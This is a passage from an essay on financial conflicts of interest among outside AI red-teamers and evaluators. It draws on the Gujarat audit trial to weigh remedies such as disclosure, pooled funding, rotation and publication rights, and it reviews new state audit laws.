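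A tester who hopes to work for a developer doesn't want to offend the people who may interview them. A salaried job there could be worth far more than any testing fee. Koivula and Tlaie compare assessors who later join a company they assessed to regulators who move to firms they used to oversee. A job-seeker may go easy on the company's decisions, but they also want to look clever, which could lead them to favour one spectacular attack over a list of dull faults that affect more users.

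In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the commentator Anton Leicht argues that developers have used somewhat frightening results about their models' capabilities to their own advantage, for example by featuring them in system cards. A developer can benefit from a finding that its model is dangerously good at hacking, because this also advertises the model's capability, but not from a finding that the company ignored its own safety rules. A tester who wanted to please a developer might therefore be frank about what the model can do but say little about the safeguards or the company's conduct.

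### A worked example

Suppose a testing firm has found a serious flaw in a developer's model and must decide how to describe it. Renewing its contract with the developer would be worth $200,000 to the firm, which believes renewal is 80% likely after a mild report and 60% likely after a severe one (all figures are invented). The expected value of the firm's future business is therefore $160,000 if the report is mild and $120,000 if it is severe, so the expected cost of being candid is $40,000.

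Silence is also risky, because another team may find the same flaw, or a criminal may use it, and people may learn that the firm knew. If the chance of such exposure is 10%, the expected cost of silence exceeds $40,000 only if exposure would cost the firm more than $400,000 in lost clients and reputation, which is twice the value of the future business.

In general, let V be the value of future business, m and s the chances of renewal after a mild and a severe report, q the chance of exposure, and L the loss that exposure would cause. Candour makes financial sense when

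q × L > V × (m − s).

The developer in this example is not especially vindictive, and would probably renew even after a severe report. It may not penalise candour at all, because the testing firm's decision depends on how it believes the developer will react. The result also depends heavily on the chance of exposure. If NDAs and secrecy reduce that chance from 10% to 2%, exposure would have to cost the firm more than $2 million to deter it from softening its report. A large firm with many clients might lose that much, but a freelancer couldn't.

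The calculation leaves out honesty, and many testers would report the flaw even if they lost money by doing so. It also leaves out the fee for the present job. Even if that fee doesn't depend on the results, as at OpenAI, the $40,000 doesn't change, because it comes entirely from work the firm hopes to get later.

Different safeguards change different parts of the calculation:

| Safeguard | What it changes | Effect in the example |
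|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the developer chooses and pays the tester | The gap between the 80% and 60% chances of renewal | With no gap, candour costs nothing |
| Rotation, which limits how long a tester may work for one developer | The value of future business | It falls to zero in the last permitted year, but not before |
| A limit on income from one client | The value of future business | Halving it to $100,000 reduces the cost of candour to $20,000 |
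| A ban on owning the developer's shares | A further loss from candour | If the tester's shares would lose $10,000, the ban keeps the cost at $40,000 instead of $50,000 |
| A second team that repeats some of the tests | The chance of exposure | If it doubles to 20%, exposure need only cost more than $200,000 |
| The threat of losing a licence | The cost of exposure | Silence stops paying once the total loss passes $400,000 |
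| A right to publish | The rewards of candour | If a frank public report brings in $40,000 of other work, candour costs nothing |
| Disclosure of the tie | Possibly the chance of exposure | Readers may look harder, but the $40,000 remains |

### Who pays for testing now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, maps the evaluations that developers cite in 75 public system cards to the people who ran them and to their funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so average slightly more than two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

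The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably misses some ties. It can't show whether evaluators who take money from developers report fewer problems than others. Concentrated funding is also a risk, even where the money comes from donors. If one large donor changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose income at once and have to ask developers for work.

Haize Labs, which tested GPT-4o, shows how hard it is for a company to avoid these ties. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, told Sherwood News that the firm was started partly because nobody could simply trust leading developers' claims that their models were the safest. He said the models had to be tested by someone "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". But he also said that OpenAI had paid Haize Labs for its red teaming and that Anthropic was a customer.

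Taken literally, Tang's phrase rules out his own company, though he may only have meant that testers shouldn't belong to the company that built the model. He was open about who paid him. Having two rival developers as clients may also help, since losing one wouldn't necessarily end the business. But Anthropic was a customer when he praised its testing in the same interview, which is a reason to discount the praise a little.

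Another company, Scale AI, has advertised a job that combines red teaming with sales. The *Strategic Projects Lead, Red Team* would manage day-to-day relations with frontier developers and "grow accounts from one-off projects into ongoing scope". They would also help launch public benchmarks and shape "the framing, the rollout, and the narrative". Base pay ranges from $121,600 to $190,000, and employees in eligible jobs also receive shares in Scale.

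The listing doesn't give this person control over benchmark scores, and Scale may keep the staff who calculate them away from sales. But if a benchmark embarrassed a large client, the employee who helped present the result publicly might also have to persuade that client to buy more testing.

None of these examples shows that a tie softened a report. To find out whether ties have this effect, somebody would have to give testers with and without ties the same model, time and access, and compare their findings. Researchers have done something similar with factory pollution.

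### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

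Gujarat already had rules against abuse. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed recertification every two years, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment had spent about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

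The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 of them under the existing system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

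Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' work under each system, so it couldn't be explained just by the new system attracting more honest auditors. Auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate once the incentives changed, although earlier researchers had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

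The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They expected the changes to reinforce each other, because a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if no one repeated the measurements, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

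Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and there are several reasons to be cautious about applying them to red teaming. Another technician can repeat a pollution reading at the same outlet with the same equipment, but if a second red team finds a flaw that the first one missed, it may be unclear whether the first was lenient, unlucky or short of time. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant or have its electricity cut off, which gave the plants a reason to respond to honest reports. And there were 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to make random assignments hard to predict. If only two firms can judge a model's biological risks, the developer will have a good idea of which one it will get.

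The 80% improvement also started from a system that everybody involved considered broken, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators routinely falsify results, so it would be wrong to expect an effect of the same size. The comparison between the two groups is more useful because it shows the same firms reporting differently under different terms. A developer that says it hires testers of good character hasn't dealt with the effect of those terms. The evaluators who told Axios that they now get only days with a model are like auditors whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, because neither can do the full job on the terms they are offered.

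The size of the future business may matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business to lose. This fits the invented example above, in which the tester has more to lose by being candid when the contract is worth more.

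### The case for allowing these ties

A ban on all such ties would exclude some useful testers. Customers know how people use a model in practice. A hospital that uses one to draft letters to patients might notice a wrong dose that a professional attacker would not think to look for. Suppliers that have tested several versions of a model know where it failed before. Former employees know which of the company's safeguards its staff doubted.

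There aren't many experts to choose from either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that many people with the necessary expertise own shares in frontier developers. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors, it says, but including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the subject but also have a stake in it.

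Fees also pay for work that might not happen otherwise. Koivula and Tlaie describe donations as unpredictable and too small to support testing on the scale that governments and the public now want. If developers paid nothing, testing would fall to people who could afford to work for free. Few biologists or nurses could spend two unpaid months testing GPT-4, as Labenz did.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, makes a narrower argument. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) claims that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, supplement a developer's expertise and add "methodological independence". A paid supplier may well have that kind of independence if it chooses its own methods, but that doesn't make it financially independent. It can still worry about its next contract when it writes up the results.

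Developers could get much of the benefit of working with people who have ties to them by giving those people a limited role. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who has recently left a frontier developer could work as a subcontractor on a specific technical question while another person leads the audit. They recognise that the subcontractor could end up doing all the real work, with the other person leading in name only. Among other safeguards, they suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

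### Disclosure

The easiest remedy is to tell readers about the tie. According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and forbids payment that depends on the results. Evaluators can follow the standard without waiting for a law. A reader who knows that a firm gets half its income from a developer can then treat a favorable report with some suspicion.

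But readers have no reliable way to decide how much suspicion is fair. They learn from a disclosure that a report might be biased, but not whether it is. Disclosure also barely changes the tester's incentives. Still, secrecy is worse, and current practice often falls short even of basic disclosure. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes don't name their outside evaluators, and nobody can look up the ties of an unnamed firm. OpenAI does publish testers' names, but readers can't tell from a name and a university whether a chemist also runs a start-up that depends on OpenAI's models.

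*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard template that would make such gaps easier to see. The template covers who the auditor is, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A developer could put this information in its system card instead of publishing a separate document. For individual red-teamers, one line might be enough, for example "customer since 2024, unpaid, no shares". If 100 people took part, even a count of how many were customers or shareholders would be an improvement.

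### Limits on shares and income

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. This is sensible for people who can sell, but many frontier developers are private companies, so a former employee may be unable to sell shares at short notice. Indirect ownership also complicates the rule, because index funds may hold shares in a developer or in a company that owns part of one. A tester whose pension includes a tiny stake in Google has much less to lose than one whose savings are mostly in OpenAI shares, and a workable rule would treat them differently.

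Limits on income are harder to apply. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees often counts as a threat to the firm's independence. If a firm tested models only for five frontier developers and earned the same from each, every client would provide 20% of its fees and exceed both limits. To accept $200,000 from one developer and stay within 10%, a firm would need total fees of at least $2 million.

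Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold for AI may have to be higher. A firm could also stay below it by working for smaller AI companies or by selling services other than audits. Selling other services can create a new conflict if the buyer is a company the firm also audits. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. They say Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

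A cooling-off period, which makes people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits, deals with prospective employees similarly. It would be a heavy burden in a field with so few experts. Someone who tests models for four developers and has to wait two years before joining any of them would be shut out of most of the best-paid jobs in the profession during that time.

### Pooled funding and rotation

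Koivula and Tlaie propose replacing direct payment with a common fund, which developers would contribute to and which would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it spends on equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each top company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

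In the worked example, such a fund would remove the gap between the two chances of renewal, provided that its managers didn't mind severe reports. It is also the remedy closest to what worked in Gujarat. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should start the fund, and the Forum represents the companies being assessed. If contributions are voluntary, developers that dislike the results can stop paying, so the fund as a whole may come to depend on their goodwill.

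A fund wouldn't give assessors access to unreleased models either. A developer that can't choose the assessor could delay access, shorten it or limit it to a weaker version of the model. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the plants had to use the auditor they were given.

Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit. In September 2026, Anthropic was still planning to pay Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, directly.

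Rotation is simpler. Koivula and Tlaie would replace an assessor after a set period of working with the same developer, as companies listed in the United Kingdom must do with their auditors. In the United States, three former heads of the financial regulator testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation around the time of the 2002 accounting reforms, but lawmakers didn't adopt it.

Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop the false reports, which suggests that rotation alone is not enough. An auditor who had to leave one plant could find work at another, and a reputation for leniency helped. The same could happen among a handful of AI developers, whose staff know each other and often move between companies. Rotation also means that each new team needs time to learn how a model and its safeguards work, which might take up most of a test that lasts only days.

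### The right to publish

A right to publish protects a tester who has already decided to be candid. If a developer can block publication, a severe report may harm the tester's business without informing anyone outside the company. With the right to publish, the tester can at least earn a reputation for honesty, which may attract other clients and donors. METR has this right with Anthropic, but most evaluators and nearly all individual red-teamers don't have it.

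Nobody has to use the right, and a firm that hopes for more work can leave the worst finding out of its report without the developer censoring anything. A few more rules would make this harder. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for an undemanding auditor, and they want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Koivula and Tlaie add a protected channel for reporting interference, which Labenz didn't have in 2022, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

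Brundage and colleagues also recommend an independent body to inspect the auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, like the American board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. This proposal comes closest to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Inspections would work best for findings that another team can reproduce, and for checking whether the tester recorded serious flaws that are missing from the report.

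### New audit rules in Illinois and California

Two American states have begun to turn some of these ideas into law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules and argues for testing that covers everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. Kalkar, Chowdhury and their colleagues themselves belong to organisations in the evaluation field.

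Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the law as requiring them to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of compliance with the relevant section. The word "retain" appears to leave the choice of auditor and the payment with the developer, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. The law does prevent developers from avoiding bad news by having no audit at all. It may not lead to much new red teaming, because an auditor can check compliance without attacking a model.

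California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate evaluators that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations seeking the designation must obtain it by 2028, but developers don't have to hire designated evaluators. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration could make it easier to find out who is in the business and to act against those who mislead the public, although the power to remove bad auditors achieved little in Gujarat while nobody was checking their readings.

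The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose models already refers to qualified independent evaluators, but the details remain open. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop on how independent these evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have.

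All these rules mainly cover organisations that audit or verify. A customer who gets early access to a model and reports what they find would probably not need a licence, designation or register entry. Whether outsiders learn of their commercial tie would still depend on what the developer and the customer choose to disclose.
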